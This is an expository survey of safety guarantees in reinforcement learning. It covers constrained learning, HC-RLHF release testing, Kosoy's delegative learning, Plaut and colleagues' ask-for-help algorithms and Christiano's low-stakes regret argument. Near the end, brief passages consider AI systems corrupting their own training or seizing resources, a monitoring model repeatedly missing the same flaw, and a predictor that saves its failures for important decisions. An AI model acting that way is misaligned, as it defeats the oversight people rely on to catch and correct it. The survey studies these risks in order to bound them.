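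A learner that weighs risks by a prior may stop exploring. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on, and the prior assigns a probability of one half to that round never coming. Trying the second action at the start is worth at least 0.5875 on average, compared with 0.5 for ignoring it. If the learner tries it in round 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, so the learner stops trying it. The learner is no longer asymptotically optimal, because it may be missing a reward of 1, but Cohen and colleagues consider its behaviour reasonable. They propose leaving exploration to a mentor.

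### Safe in the long run or for a lifetime

Michael Cohen had proved that a certain agent becomes harmless in the long run with probability 1. In the LessWrong post *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, he asks whether anyone could prove that an agent is safe for its entire lifetime.

Suppose an agent interprets evidence about human values perfectly. Since it can learn almost any values, some sequence of observations would presumably convince it that every human was better off dead. Cosmic rays occasionally flip bits in a computer's memory, and they have a tiny but positive probability of producing exactly that sequence. The agent is therefore not safe for its lifetime with probability 1. It may still be safe asymptotically, because over a long enough time the share of flipped bits settles at a small value that a competent learner can allow for. Cohen accepts the risk from cosmic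 rays and asks what guarantee designers should aim for instead of lifetime safety with probability 1.

One reply suggests a bound guaranteeing that by time T the agent is within ε of optimal with probability 1 − δ. This excludes the cosmic rays by allowing a small probability δ of failure. According to the reply, such a bound should be possible for Markov decision processes but probably not for general environments.

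Another reply points out that a possible event can still be unlikely over the agent's lifetime, especially if the agent becomes harder to persuade as it gathers data. The total risk depends on how fast the risk per round falls. If the chance of disaster in round t is 0.001/t², the risks in all rounds add up to less than 0.002. If it is 0.001/t, they add up to about 0.014 over a million rounds and keep growing without limit. A proof that the risk per round goes to zero therefore doesn't show that the lifetime risk is small.

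According to a third reply, Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning already gives more than asymptotic safety, because it bounds regret from the start with the help of an advisor who avoids traps. The proposed assumption for more general environments is that a baseline policy never strays too far from the best course, measured by the time it would take to return. One objection is that returning is usually impossible in the real world. The answer given is that most reasonable-looking actions have no very important irreversible consequences, so the assumption holds approximately. This seems right for most everyday actions, but the guarantee is only as good as the approximation, which fails for the rare actions that matter for safety.

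### Staying within a limit during training

Constrained learning makes a separate promise about harm. The learner maximises reward while keeping the expected cost of each episode below a limit, where cost measures harm. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) defines the hard constraint violation over K episodes as

Σ max(0, expected cost of π_k − limit), summed over k = 1, …, K.

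Because of the maximum, safe episodes can't make up for unsafe ones. With a limit of 0.1, a policy with an expected cost of 0.2 followed by one with a cost of 0 gives a violation of 0.1, even though their average cost equals the limit.

Earlier algorithms had regret and constraint violation that were both of order √K. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reduces the violation to zero, with high probability, while keeping regret at order √K. Its algorithm is optimistic about rewards and pessimistic about costs, and it must start from a policy whose expected cost is known to be strictly below the limit. If a policy that safe exists but the learner doesn't know one, the violation isn't zero, but it no longer grows with K.

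The safe policy supplies the outside information that is missing in the Heaven-or-Hell problem. It also lets the learner experiment a little. Suppose the limit on expected cost is 0.1 per episode, the safe policy has an expected cost of 0.05, and no episode can cost more than 1. In each episode, the learner can then try something completely unknown with probability 1/19 and follow the safe policy otherwise, and its expected cost is still at most 0.1.

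An algorithm can therefore have zero violation and still allow a lot of harm. If an episode costs 1 when someone is badly hurt and 0 otherwise, a limit of 0.1 allows someone to be badly hurt in 100,000 of a million episodes. The limit can't be zero, because the theory assumes there is a strictly safe policy, one whose cost is below the limit, and that cost would then have to be negative. The theory also assumes that the environment resets after each episode.

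*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) brings this kind of guarantee to RLHF. Common methods raise the penalty for harm after the policy has crossed a limit, so the policy may cross it repeatedly before converging. The paper's algorithm, ZO-LBPG, is designed to keep every policy it runs within the limits, including the slightly altered policies it uses to gather feedback. It starts from a policy known to satisfy each harmlessness requirement with some margin, then repeats three steps.

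1. People judge whether individual outputs meet each requirement. From their answers, the algorithm makes a cautious estimate of the remaining margins.
2. It changes the policy's parameters slightly in many random directions, and people compare the outputs before and after each change. This shows which changes improve helpfulness and which reduce harm.
3. It updates the policy by a step small enough that, given the possible errors in the estimates, no margin can fall to zero.

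The algorithm maximises helpfulness plus a small multiple of the logarithm of each margin. The logarithm goes to minus infinity as a margin approaches zero, which pushes the policy away from the limit.

The judgements in step 1 are needed because comparisons don't reveal absolute levels of harm. Under a logistic link function, a person has a 50% chance of approving an output exactly at the limit.

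To reach a final policy within ε of the best one that satisfies the limits, ZO-LBPG needs on the order of ε⁻⁸ + d⁵ε⁻⁷ feedback queries, where d here is the number of policy parameters. With ε = 0.1 and only ten parameters, that is about a trillion queries before constants and logarithms. In experiments on a small synthetic problem and a language-model task, ZO-LBPG kept all margins positive throughout training. The comparison method crossed the limit repeatedly but came closer to the best reward.

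### Testing a model before release

A developer can also train a model without a guarantee and test it before anyone uses it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this called HC-RLHF. The method first trains one model to predict helpfulness and another, the cost model, to predict harm. It then trains a language model to be helpful while keeping a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the language model's average cost below a threshold τ.

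Finally, they run the language model on m prompts that they had set aside and calculate an upper limit on its average cost with Student's t-test:

average cost + t × (standard deviation)/√m.

Here t depends on m and on the permitted failure probability δ. If the upper limit is at most τ, HC-RLHF returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to an earlier model. For example, if δ = 0.1, τ = 0, the average cost is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 10, the upper limit with 4,000 prompts is about −0.3, so the model passes. With 100 prompts the limit is about 0.8, and the model fails.

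The theorem states that the probability of HC-RLHF returning a model whose true average cost exceeds τ is at most δ. This probability counts all runs, including those in which no model passes, so the chance that a model which passed is unsafe can be higher than δ. For example, if training produced only unsafe models and δ were 0.1, up to a tenth of them could pass, and every model returned would be unsafe.

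The guarantee also applies to the average cost. If 99% of responses cost −5 and 1% cost 100, the average is −3.95, so the model easily passes at a threshold of 0. The t-test assumes that the sample average is normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples unless extreme costs are very rare. Chittepu and colleagues note that Hoeffding's inequality avoids this assumption if costs are bounded. They also assume that prompts after release come from the same distribution as those in the test, and say that users who rephrase harmful requests to evade detection could weaken the guarantee.

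Cost here means the cost model's prediction, so the theorem doesn't cover harm that the model fails to detect. A threshold of 0 also doesn't seem to correspond to any fixed level of harm, because Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model only on comparisons, which don't fix the absolute level of cost. They leave out the extra terms that an earlier method, Safe RLHF, used to push harmful and harmless responses to opposite sides of zero.

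Chittepu and colleagues checked the failure rate by running HC-RLHF 30 times on resampled data, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a threshold of 0 and δ = 0.1. None of the 30 resulting models was unsafe by the cost model's scores. If the runs were independent, the failure rate would be below about 9.5% with 95% confidence, which barely confirms the guaranteed limit of 10%.

A second experiment used a model with 3 billion parameters and thresholds of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, but there was only one run at each threshold. The stricter training did not seem to make the model less helpful. GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts and rated HC-RLHF more helpful in 55% of cases and less helpful in 30%. It rated HC-RLHF more harmless in 46% and less harmless in 29%.

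## Asking a mentor before acting

In the Heaven-or-Hell problem, the learner doesn't know which action leads where and can't safely find out by trying. In the theories below, the learner can ask a mentor before risking the dangerous action. The mentor is a person or system that already knows the environment and shows which action it would take in the current state.

### Delegating doubtful actions

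In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the learner can hand the decision in any round to the mentor, whom Kosoy calls an advisor. The mentor then acts in the learner's place, and the learner sees both the action and the state that follows.

The learner starts with a list of M hypotheses, one of which must be true. Each hypothesis specifies how the environment responds to every action and how the mentor behaves in every state. There are finitely many states and actions, and the learner knows the reward of each state. Under every hypothesis, the mentor must never take an action that leads into a trap, and in every state it must take a long-run optimal action with probability greater than p.

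Any action that the mentor sometimes takes is therefore free of traps, and the algorithm relies on this.

1. The learner draws a hypothesis at random, according to its current beliefs, and plans to follow the best policy under that hypothesis for a fixed number of rounds.
2. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses still on its list. If the mentor would sometimes take this action under every one of them, the learner takes it.
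3. Otherwise it delegates.
4. After each round, it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold q.

Suppose there are two hypotheses, one in which left leads to Heaven and one in which right does. The learner samples the first hypothesis and plans to go left. Under the second hypothesis the mentor would never go left, so the learner delegates to the mentor. The mentor goes right, which rules out the first hypothesis, so the learner needs to delegate only once.

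The learner can also do better than its mentor, because Kosoy uses the mentor to identify safe actions and has the learner find out from experience which of them are good. Suppose Heaven offers ten harmless actions, one with a reward of 1 per round and the others 0.4, and the mentor picks among them at random. The mentor's average reward is 0.46. The mentor sometimes takes each action, and this establishes that all ten are safe, so the learner can try them alone and settle on the best. A learner that always delegated would lose an average of 0.54 per round forever.

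The learner rarely delegates because it does so only when its hypotheses disagree about what the mentor might do, so the mentor's choice tends to rule some of them out. Kosoy proves that each delegation provides information of at least order pq on average. With M hypotheses, the learner's initial uncertainty is log M, so the expected number of delegations is of order log M/(pq). For ten hypotheses, p = 0.1 and q = 0.01, that is about 2,300 delegations.

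Without the threshold q, a very unlikely hypothesis in which an action is a trap could force the learner to keep delegating. But the threshold also creates a risk that the learner will discard the true hypothesis and then take an action that is a trap. Averaged over the hypotheses, the probability of discarding the true one is at most q(M − 1), or 9% in this example. Kosoy therefore lowers q for longer runs.

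### The size of Kosoy's bound

Kosoy discounts future rewards by a factor γ per round, so roughly the first T = 1/(1 − γ) rounds matter. The bound on total regret against the best policy is then

C × (M⁶ log M × (1/p + A) × (b + 1))^(1/4) × T^(3/4),

where A is the number of actions, b measures how much reward a non-fatal mistake can lose, and C is an unspecified constant. The number of delegations is of order T^(1/4). For a million rounds, T^(3/4) is about 32,000 and T^(1/4) is about 32.

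The other factors in the bound are large. With ten hypotheses, ten actions, p = 0.1, b = 10 and C = 1, the regret bound is 150 × T^(3/4), which exceeds T until about 500 million rounds. It guarantees an average regret of 0.1 only after about five trillion rounds, with around 840,000 delegations. Doubling the number of hypotheses multiplies the rounds required by more than 64. Ten independent yes-or-no uncertainties about the environment make 1,024 hypotheses, and the bound is then uninformative for the first 10²¹ rounds.

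Cohen and Hutter (2020) and Cohen and colleagues (2021) also combined Bayesian learning with requests for help. According to Plaut and colleagues, most earlier work on asking for help concerns only safety. They also say that the reward guarantees in the two Cohen papers measure performance from the state the learner's own past errors have led to, as asymptotic optimality does.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

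Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do without a list of hypotheses. They first set reward aside and consider only catastrophes, by which they mean irreparable harm of any size. The payoff μ_t in round t is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The probability of getting through the whole run is then the product

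μ_1 × μ_2 × … × μ_T.

The chance of avoiding catastrophe over all rounds is the product of the chances for each round, so a risk of one in a million per round leaves a 37% chance of surviving a million rounds. The 2024 paper defines regret as the difference between the mentor's product and the learner's, while the later work on environments without resets uses the difference between their logarithms. If the mentor is certain to be safe and the expected difference in logarithms is 0.1, the learner avoids catastrophe with probability at least exp(−0.1), or about 90%.

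Sublinear regret is far too weak a goal here. Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe and the learner runs a risk of 0.001 in each of T = 1,000,000 rounds. Adding up the shortfalls gives a regret of 1,000, which is √T, but the probability of surviving every round is about exp(−1000). Plaut and colleagues therefore require subconstant regret, meaning that total regret, not just average regret, goes to zero as T grows.

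T is the planned length of the run, and the learner uses it to decide how cautious to be. A learner that will run for a million rounds is more careful from the first round than one that will run for a thousand. Its total risk can therefore be lower, even though total risk can't fall during a run.

The learner never observes the payoffs, because in practice people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. All the learner's information therefore comes from the mentor's actions.

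### Why a safe mentor is not enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that without more structure, any learner that makes a sublinear number of queries has worst-case regret that goes to 1. This means that in the worst case, the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would be certain to avoid.

In the proof, a learner sees a random number between 0 and 1 in each round and chooses between two actions. The proof divides the interval into equal sections, and a separate coin toss for each section decides which action is safe there. The other action's risk rises gradually from zero at the edges of the section to a small peak in the middle. Both actions are safe at the edges, so the safe action can change from one section to the next without a sudden jump in risk. Because the coin tosses are independent, the mentor's answer about one section gives no information about the others.

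With a million rounds, 1,000 queries, 10,000 sections and a peak risk of 0.00005, at least 9,000 sections never receive a query, so the learner has to guess in each of them. It guesses wrong half the time, and a wrong action carries an average risk of 0.000025. Over the million rounds, these risks add up to about 11, so the learner has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of surviving.

The number of sections must be between the number of queries and the number of rounds. With fewer sections than queries, the learner could ask about every section. With a million sections, the peak risk would have to be a hundred times smaller to keep the slope the same. Even a learner that was wrong in every round would then have at least a 61% chance of surviving.

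The theorem holds even if the learner knows all the inputs in advance. The learner still fails because the mentor's policy can be more complicated in longer runs, with a new arbitrary choice in each section of the run.

### Asking in unfamiliar states

The positive result needs two assumptions. The first is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension v, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the policies in the class can produce every possible combination of two actions. The class of rules that take one action above a cut-off and the other below it has a VC dimension of 1. A class that allows every pattern of actions on 10,000 sections has a VC dimension of 10,000.

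A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are smooth, meaning that in each round, no set of inputs is more than 1/σ times as likely as under some fixed baseline distribution. If an adversary can pick the exact inputs, the class needs a finite Littlestone dimension. This is the number of mistakes the adversary can force on the best learner even when one policy in the class is always right. Cut-off rules have an infinite Littlestone dimension, because an adversary can keep forcing mistakes by choosing inputs close to where the cut-off might be.

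The second assumption is local generalisation. Write π^m(x) for the mentor's action in state x, where a state is a point in n-dimensional space. For some constant L and all states x and x′,

|μ_t(x, π^m(x)) − μ_t(x, π^m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′).

Using the mentor's answer from a similar state adds little risk. For example, if the state is the size of a spot on an X-ray and L is 0.01 per millimetre, treating a 3.1 mm spot as the mentor treated a 3 mm one adds at most 0.001 to the risk.

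Local generalisation doesn't help if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, because the section-by-section problem already satisfies that condition. A simple policy class isn't enough by itself either. If any departure from the mentor's action were certain to be fatal, the learner would have to avoid every mistake, which Plaut and colleagues prove is impossible even with smooth inputs and a finite VC dimension.

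Their algorithm adds a test of familiarity to an ordinary learner.

1. The ordinary learner, trained on the mentor's answers to questions asked at random, proposes an action.
2. The algorithm finds the nearest recorded state in which the mentor took that same action.
3. If that state is farther away than a threshold ε, the algorithm asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and records the state.
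4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

The ordinary learner keeps mistakes rare, and the familiarity test limits the harm of each one. If the algorithm acts alone, the mentor took the same action in some state within ε, so by local generalisation the action adds at most Lε to the risk. With N random queries, the ordinary learner makes about (T/N) v log N mistakes, and the total added risk is therefore at most about

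Lε × (T/N) v log N.

Plaut and colleagues later published a version in which N is T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε is T^(−1/(n+1)). Total regret, the sum of the added risks, is then of order T^(−1/(2n+2)), ignoring the other factors. For n = 1 and a million rounds, the learner asks roughly 32,000 random questions and makes about 32 mistakes. Each mistake adds at most 0.001 to the risk, so the total is about 0.03. The factor log T raises this to 0.44, even with v = 1 and L = 1.

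Both settings depend on the horizon T. Plaut and colleagues say that a standard doubling trick removes the need to know T, by restarting the algorithm with a longer horizon whenever the current one runs out. The trick doesn't seem to work for subconstant regret. If a learner runs a 1% risk of catastrophe in its first hundred rounds, every longer run includes that 1%, so the total risk can't go to zero. If the catastrophe also ends all future reward, regret grows linearly. A developer who wants this guarantee has to decide in advance how long the system will run.

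### Earning reward without resets

A learner that only avoids catastrophe could be useless, as a surgical robot would be if it never operated. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends the theory to learners that earn reward in a Markov decision process with traps and no resets. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the learner's when the two run separately for T rounds from the same starting state. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the learner enters Hell in the first round, regret is T − 1.

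The proof consists of three reductions, each of which turns a guarantee for one problem into a guarantee for a harder one.

1. Random querying turns a learner that gets feedback in every round into one that gets it only when it asks.
2. The familiarity test turns that learner into one that avoids catastrophe.
3. Any learner that is guaranteed to avoid catastrophe almost as well as the mentor also earns almost as much reward.

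The third reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged. It works because the guarantee covers every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation, and the learner can't see which one applies. Staying still may prevent a crash, but it is fatal if the catastrophe is a patient not receiving medicine in time. To be safe under every such definition of catastrophe, the learner has to stay close to the mentor in everything that affects what happens next.

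To make this precise, Plaut and colleagues split regret into two parts. Action-based regret is what the learner loses by acting differently from the mentor in the states that the learner visits. State-based regret is what it loses by visiting worse states than the mentor would. For the state-based part, they choose payoffs that represent the probabilities of moving to particular states. If the learner's total regret under all such payoffs is at most R, then in any round the probability of being in a given set of states differs between learner and mentor by at most about R. With rewards between 0 and 1, this loses at most R per round, or TR over the run. Action-based regret adds at most another R, so

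Regret(T) ≤ (T + 1) × R.

R has to be subconstant because one wrong step can lose the reward of all the remaining rounds. Even a fixed 1% chance of such a step would make regret linear.

The final theorem assumes that the mentor's policy is in a known class with finite VC dimension v and that the distribution of the next state is always smooth. Local generalisation now applies to the environment's transitions, so that borrowing the mentor's action from a nearby state changes the probabilities of the next state by at most L times the distance. Rewards need not satisfy it. There is then an algorithm with

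regret of order L × T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (v log T + 1/σ),

queries of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (v + 1/σ + Dⁿ),

where Dⁿ stands for the expected nth power of the largest distance between two visited states. A finite Littlestone dimension can replace v, and smoothness is then unnecessary. The theorem is for two actions, but running one copy of the learner for each action extends it to more. Plaut and colleagues believe that this is the first guarantee of sublinear regret for environments with traps and infinitely many states.

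The two theories of asking for help make different demands. The rates in the table leave out all other factors.

| | Kosoy | Plaut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparator | The best policy | The mentor |
| States | Finitely many | Infinitely many, with distances between them |
| Known in advance | The rewards and M complete hypotheses | A class containing the mentor's policy |
| Mentor | Avoids traps and sometimes acts optimally | Follows one fixed policy, good or bad |
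| Regret | T^(3/4) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |
| Queries | T^(1/4) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |

### The mentor's workload

The share of rounds in which the learner asks is T^(−1/(2n+2)), which depends heavily on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a state.

| Dimensions n | Queries in a million rounds | Rounds needed for a query rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10¹² |
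| 10 | 530,000 | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 930,000 | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

At one minute per answer, one person would need more than four working years to answer 530,000 queries. A system making a billion decisions per second since the Big Bang would have made fewer than 10²⁷, far fewer than 10⁴⁴.

In high dimensions, the learner rarely sees two similar states. Halving ε can multiply the number of states it has to ask about by 2ⁿ, or about 1,000 for n = 10, so the algorithm has to choose a large ε. For n = 10 and a million rounds, ε is 0.28, and with L = 1 a single mistake may raise the risk of catastrophe by 28 percentage points. Ignoring constants, the bound on total regret is 0.53, so the learner has no strong guarantee of safety even though the mentor answers more than half of all questions.

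The learner also asks random questions at the same rate until the end, in about 53% of rounds for n = 10. At a fixed T, the learner becomes self-sufficient, as Plaut and colleagues describe it, only in the sense that a longer planned run would have a lower rate of asking from the start.

The original 2024 algorithm needed T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) queries. For n = 1 and a million rounds, it needed 100,000 queries to reach a regret of about 0.01. With the same number of queries, choosing N and ε well in the later analysis would reduce the regret to about 0.0001, ignoring constants. For n = 10 the gain is small, because the main obstacle is the number of states to cover.

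The high exponent may not be due to traps. Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent for regret in 2012, for infinitely many states without traps and with a similar assumption about nearby states. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting from an existing dataset, so that the learner wouldn't have to ask questions across the whole space. But a dataset of safe behaviour might leave out the unusual states where help matters most.

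### What the mentor has to be like

Low regret against a dangerous mentor does not make a learner safe. If the mentor has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe during the run, a learner with zero regret can have the same chance. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better not to build the application.

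The mentor also has to be perfectly consistent, because the proof assumes that some policy in the known class matches every answer. This assumption keeps the number of mistakes near (T/N) log N. If the mentor sometimes answers inconsistently, ordinary learning theory gives about T/√N mistakes, which is at least √T. The threshold ε can't be much below T^(−1/n) unless the algorithm asks in almost every round. Total regret in this analysis is then at least of order T^(1/2 − 1/n), which doesn't go to zero in two or more dimensions.

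If the mentor takes even one dangerous action by mistake, Plaut and colleagues' algorithm records it and may repeat it in every state within ε of the one where the mentor took it. Kosoy's learner would rule out the possibility that the action leads to a trap. Later answers outweigh a random mistake in a comparison, but the mentor's mistake here may lead to a catastrophe before anyone corrects it.

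*Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) simulates bad advice in a simpler setting, where a Bayesian learner receives data from an expert. An expert who mostly chose at random among the wrong actions at worst failed to reduce regret. An adversarial expert who rarely showed the right action made regret higher than with no advice, because the learner came to believe it was in a different world. Regret still fell to zero as the expert showed the right action more often.

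The mentor must be available in every round and answer before the learner acts. Plaut and colleagues give the examples of a doctor who supervises AI surgeons and a backup driver in an autonomous car. The doctor may have time to consider a question, but the driver may have less than a second. The learner asks about situations least like its past experience, and some of these may be just as new to the mentor. Even then, the theory treats the mentor's answers as no less reliable than usual.

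### Measuring similarity

The algorithm needs only the distance from the current state to the nearest recorded state with the same action. It doesn't need L or the coordinates of the states. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector for unfamiliar inputs, and building such a detector remains a major open problem.

Local generalisation holds only for some descriptions of the world. If the risk of cancer jumped for spots larger than 3 mm, a good measure of distance would have to place spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm far apart. Two requests to a chatbot may differ by one word, such as "not", and call for opposite answers. The designer already has to know a good deal about which differences are dangerous to choose a suitable measure.

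A missing feature can make a dangerous state look familiar. Suppose a medical system records a patient's age, weight and symptoms but not their allergies. A patient who is allergic to penicillin has the same recorded features as one for whom the mentor prescribed it. The distance between the two is zero, so the system prescribes penicillin without asking. No finite L satisfies the assumption in this case, and the system cannot detect the problem.

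The algorithm can run without a value for L, but a developer needs one to know how strong the guarantee is. If L is 100 instead of 1, the bound on regret is a hundred times as large, and the developer cannot detect the difference from the algorithm's behaviour.

Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. One reason is that it has to approximate the policy class by a finite list and keep a weight for each policy on it. For a VC dimension of 3 and a million rounds, the standard bound on the list's length is about 7 × 10²².

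### Help after a mistake, and no help at all

*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that learns to detect and avoid irreversible states and asks for human intervention only when it needs it. In one example, a robot arm pushes an object off a table. The arm can't retrieve the object, but a person can put it back, so the state is irreversible only for the robot. Help is useful after such a mistake, but the agent needs it before entering a true trap.

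A mentor may also be too expensive or unavailable. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with an option to abstain. The learner begins with a policy that works well on familiar inputs but may behave unpredictably elsewhere. It experiments only when it can guarantee that an error won't be catastrophic, which in practice limits it to inputs near the familiar ones.

If inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, this learner has sublinear expected regret, with a bound that depends on how often very unfamiliar inputs occur. Plaut proves that sublinear regret is impossible if every input is far from anything familiar, because the learner can't safely discover where acting would be worthwhile. The setting is a bandit, so abstaining leaves later inputs unchanged. A driverless car on a motorway can't abstain safely, because stopping may cause a crash.

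## Regret bounds inside safety arguments

A developer without a reliable mentor can restrict an AI system to tasks where no single decision matters much. Paul Christiano described this low-stakes setting in 2021 and argued that an ordinary regret bound is strong enough for it.

A setting is low-stakes if people care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. This requires that a few decisions cannot lead to a trap, and that AI systems cannot corrupt their own training quickly or seize resources from people. If they try, people keep collecting data and retraining, which changes the behaviour before anything irreversible happens.

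### The low-stakes bound

Suppose a system makes T decisions, and call a system aligned if it does what people intend. Let U_t(y) be the total expected value if the system outputs y in round t and then behaves as an aligned system would in every later round. Because U_t includes all later consequences, lasting damage counts in full against the decision that caused it.

Let ρ be the largest possible difference between U_t(y) and U_t(y′), which is the most harm that one decision can do. Let k be the delay before retraining, so that the system acts in round t + k with the benefit of data up to round t. Christiano's goal is a total loss, compared with an aligned system, of order at most

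ρk√T.

With a million decisions and ρ equal to a millionth of the total value at stake, the bound allows a loss of 1% of that value if the delay is 10 rounds and all of it if the delay is 1,000 rounds, ignoring constants. The bound is just as sensitive to ρ. If a single decision could destroy 1% of the total value, the bound with k = 10 would be 100 times the total value, so it would guarantee nothing.

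A longer run helps if the total value grows while ρ stays the same. Suppose each decision adds one unit of value on average and can lose at most one unit. The share of value lost is then k/√T. With k = 10, that share falls from 1% after a million decisions to 0.1% after a hundred million.

### Why retraining limits the loss

The derivation is simplest for k = 1. Write y_t for the system's actual output and y_t* for the aligned one. Then, in expectation,

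U_{t+1}(y*_{t+1}) = U_t(y_t),

because both sides describe the same course of events, in which the system makes its actual choices up to round t and behaves well from then on. When the shortfalls of all the rounds are added up, the terms in the middle cancel:

Σ [U_t(y_t*) − U_t(y_t)] = U_1(y_1*) − U_T(y_T).

The right-hand side is the value of being aligned throughout minus the value the system achieves. Suppose an aligned system would achieve 100. The learner's first output lowers the best achievable total to 97, its second leaves it at 97, and its third lowers it to 92. The shortfalls are 3, 0 and 5, which add up to a total loss of 8.

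Each shortfall is at most ρ, so this is an ordinary online learning problem. An algorithm with regret of order √T for losses between 0 and 1 loses at most order ρ√T here. The argument doesn't require future inputs to resemble past ones. If the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but each mistake causes a shortfall of at most ρ, and further training corrects the system.

Christiano says the argument for longer delays is basically the same, but a standard construction from online learning gives a smaller bound. The developer runs k copies of the learner in turn, so that each copy receives its feedback before it acts again. Each copy makes T/k decisions and loses about ρ√(T/k), for a total of ρ√(kT). With k = 1,000 in the example above, this bound is about 3% of the total value instead of all of it. But no construction can reduce the worst case much below ρk, because the system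 can make k harmful decisions before anyone retrains it.

All this assumes that training rewards the system according to U_t, which nobody can compute. Whether a decision was right may depend on facts that emerge only years later. Christiano therefore aims only for the system to do as well as an aligned one by people's expectations at the time. He considers choosing a good objective the main remaining difficulty, and he proposed the low-stakes setting partly to isolate it. Low stakes don't protect against a bad objective, since the world could deteriorate through thousands of small steps that people don't understand.

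### Convex losses and neural networks

The √T in Christiano's bound comes from a theorem about gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. Write θ_t for the model's parameters in round t, ℓ_t for the loss and g_t for its gradient. The learner sets θ_{t+1} = θ_t − ηg_t, where η is here the step size. If the loss is convex, which means roughly that it is bowl-shaped and never lies below its tangents, then for any comparator θ*

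ℓ_t(θ_t) − ℓ_t(θ*) ≤ g_t·(θ_t − θ*).

So whenever the learner does worse than θ*, a small enough step against the gradient brings it closer to θ*. Expanding the squared distance to θ* after the step gives

g_t·(θ_t − θ*) = (‖θ_t − θ*‖² − ‖θ_{t+1} − θ*‖²)/(2η) + η‖g_t‖²/2.

All the distances except the first and the last cancel in the sum over rounds. If the learner starts within distance D of θ* and no gradient is longer than G, regret is at most D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2. With η = D/(G√T), this bound equals DG√T.

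The loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters. Swapping two hidden units doesn't change the network's behaviour, so two different sets of weights can both be the best. If the loss were convex, the weights halfway between them would be just as good. But at that point the two units are identical, so the network effectively has one fewer unit and can do worse. Gradient descent on a non-convex loss can settle at a local minimum where the loss is higher than at θ*. If it is 0.1 higher, regret grows by 0.1 each round and reaches 100,000 after a million rounds.

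Christiano has only a heuristic argument for non-convex losses. If training can't find the best weights, that limits aligned and unaligned models alike, so he suggests comparing the system with the best model that training can find. Any satisfactory alignment method already needs an explanation of why an aligned model isn't much harder to find than an unaligned one, and he thinks this is basically what the regret bound needs. He also found the experiments he knew of broadly consistent with the theory.

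Measuring regret against the best model that training can find makes the bound more plausible but less informative. Low regret is then reassuring only if that model is aligned, and a developer needs separate evidence that it is.

### What the bound guarantees after deployment

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI alignment, asked Christiano whether trainers could make a system incur all the regret such a bound allows before deploying it. If total regret can never exceed some limit, and the system has already reached that limit in training, it should make almost no mistakes afterwards, whatever inputs it receives. Christiano agreed with the logic but called the plan "extremely infeasible". Trainers would have to know the exact limit and find every mistake the system could make.

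Dai then pointed out that if they fail, a system whose regret so far is 1,000 below the limit can get the next 1,000 questions wrong without violating the theorem, so asking the same question ten times doesn't protect anyone. Christiano accepted this and replied that 1,001 attempts would be enough, which he expected to be a tiny fraction of training. Dai also worried that the mistakes the bound still allows could come at any time after deployment, when human feedback might be far too slow to correct a fast system. Christiano agreed that the system would need more training at that point, and said that this is true of any machine learning system.

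They also discussed the comparator, since a bound relative to a class of models shows little if every model in the class performs badly. Christiano agreed that a developer must argue separately that some model in the class does well on the inputs that actually arise. He hoped to rely on tasks whose difficulty doesn't change as systems become more powerful, so that developers can check in advance that a model learns them.

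One such task is testing another model. Suppose model A searches for inputs on which model B misbehaves, and A misses a flaw 10% of the time. A can search again, so this doesn't mean that B fails on 10% of inputs. If the misses are independent, the chance that six searches all miss the flaw is one in a million. But the regret bound doesn't guarantee independence. As Dai's objection implies, A could miss the same flaw in every search until its total regret reaches the bound.

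The amount of regret a bound allows depends on the feedback as well as on the number of models in the class. In prediction, the next observation shows how well every model would have done, so regret can grow with only the logarithm of the number of models, as Christiano's 2015 Arbital essay notes. A reinforcement learner sees only the result of the action it took, so in the worst case it must try every option, and regret grows in proportion to their number. For a million models, this factor is about 14 in prediction and a million in the worst case for reinforcement learning, before other factors.

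### Failures saved for important decisions

The same essay describes a predictor that does well on average but fails on every important question. Suppose it makes a million predictions, of which 1,000 are important. On each of the 999,000 trivial ones, it scores 0.01 points more than any human could, for a total advantage of 9,990 points. It could then be completely wrong on all the important ones, lose at most 1,000 points, and still beat every human strategy overall.

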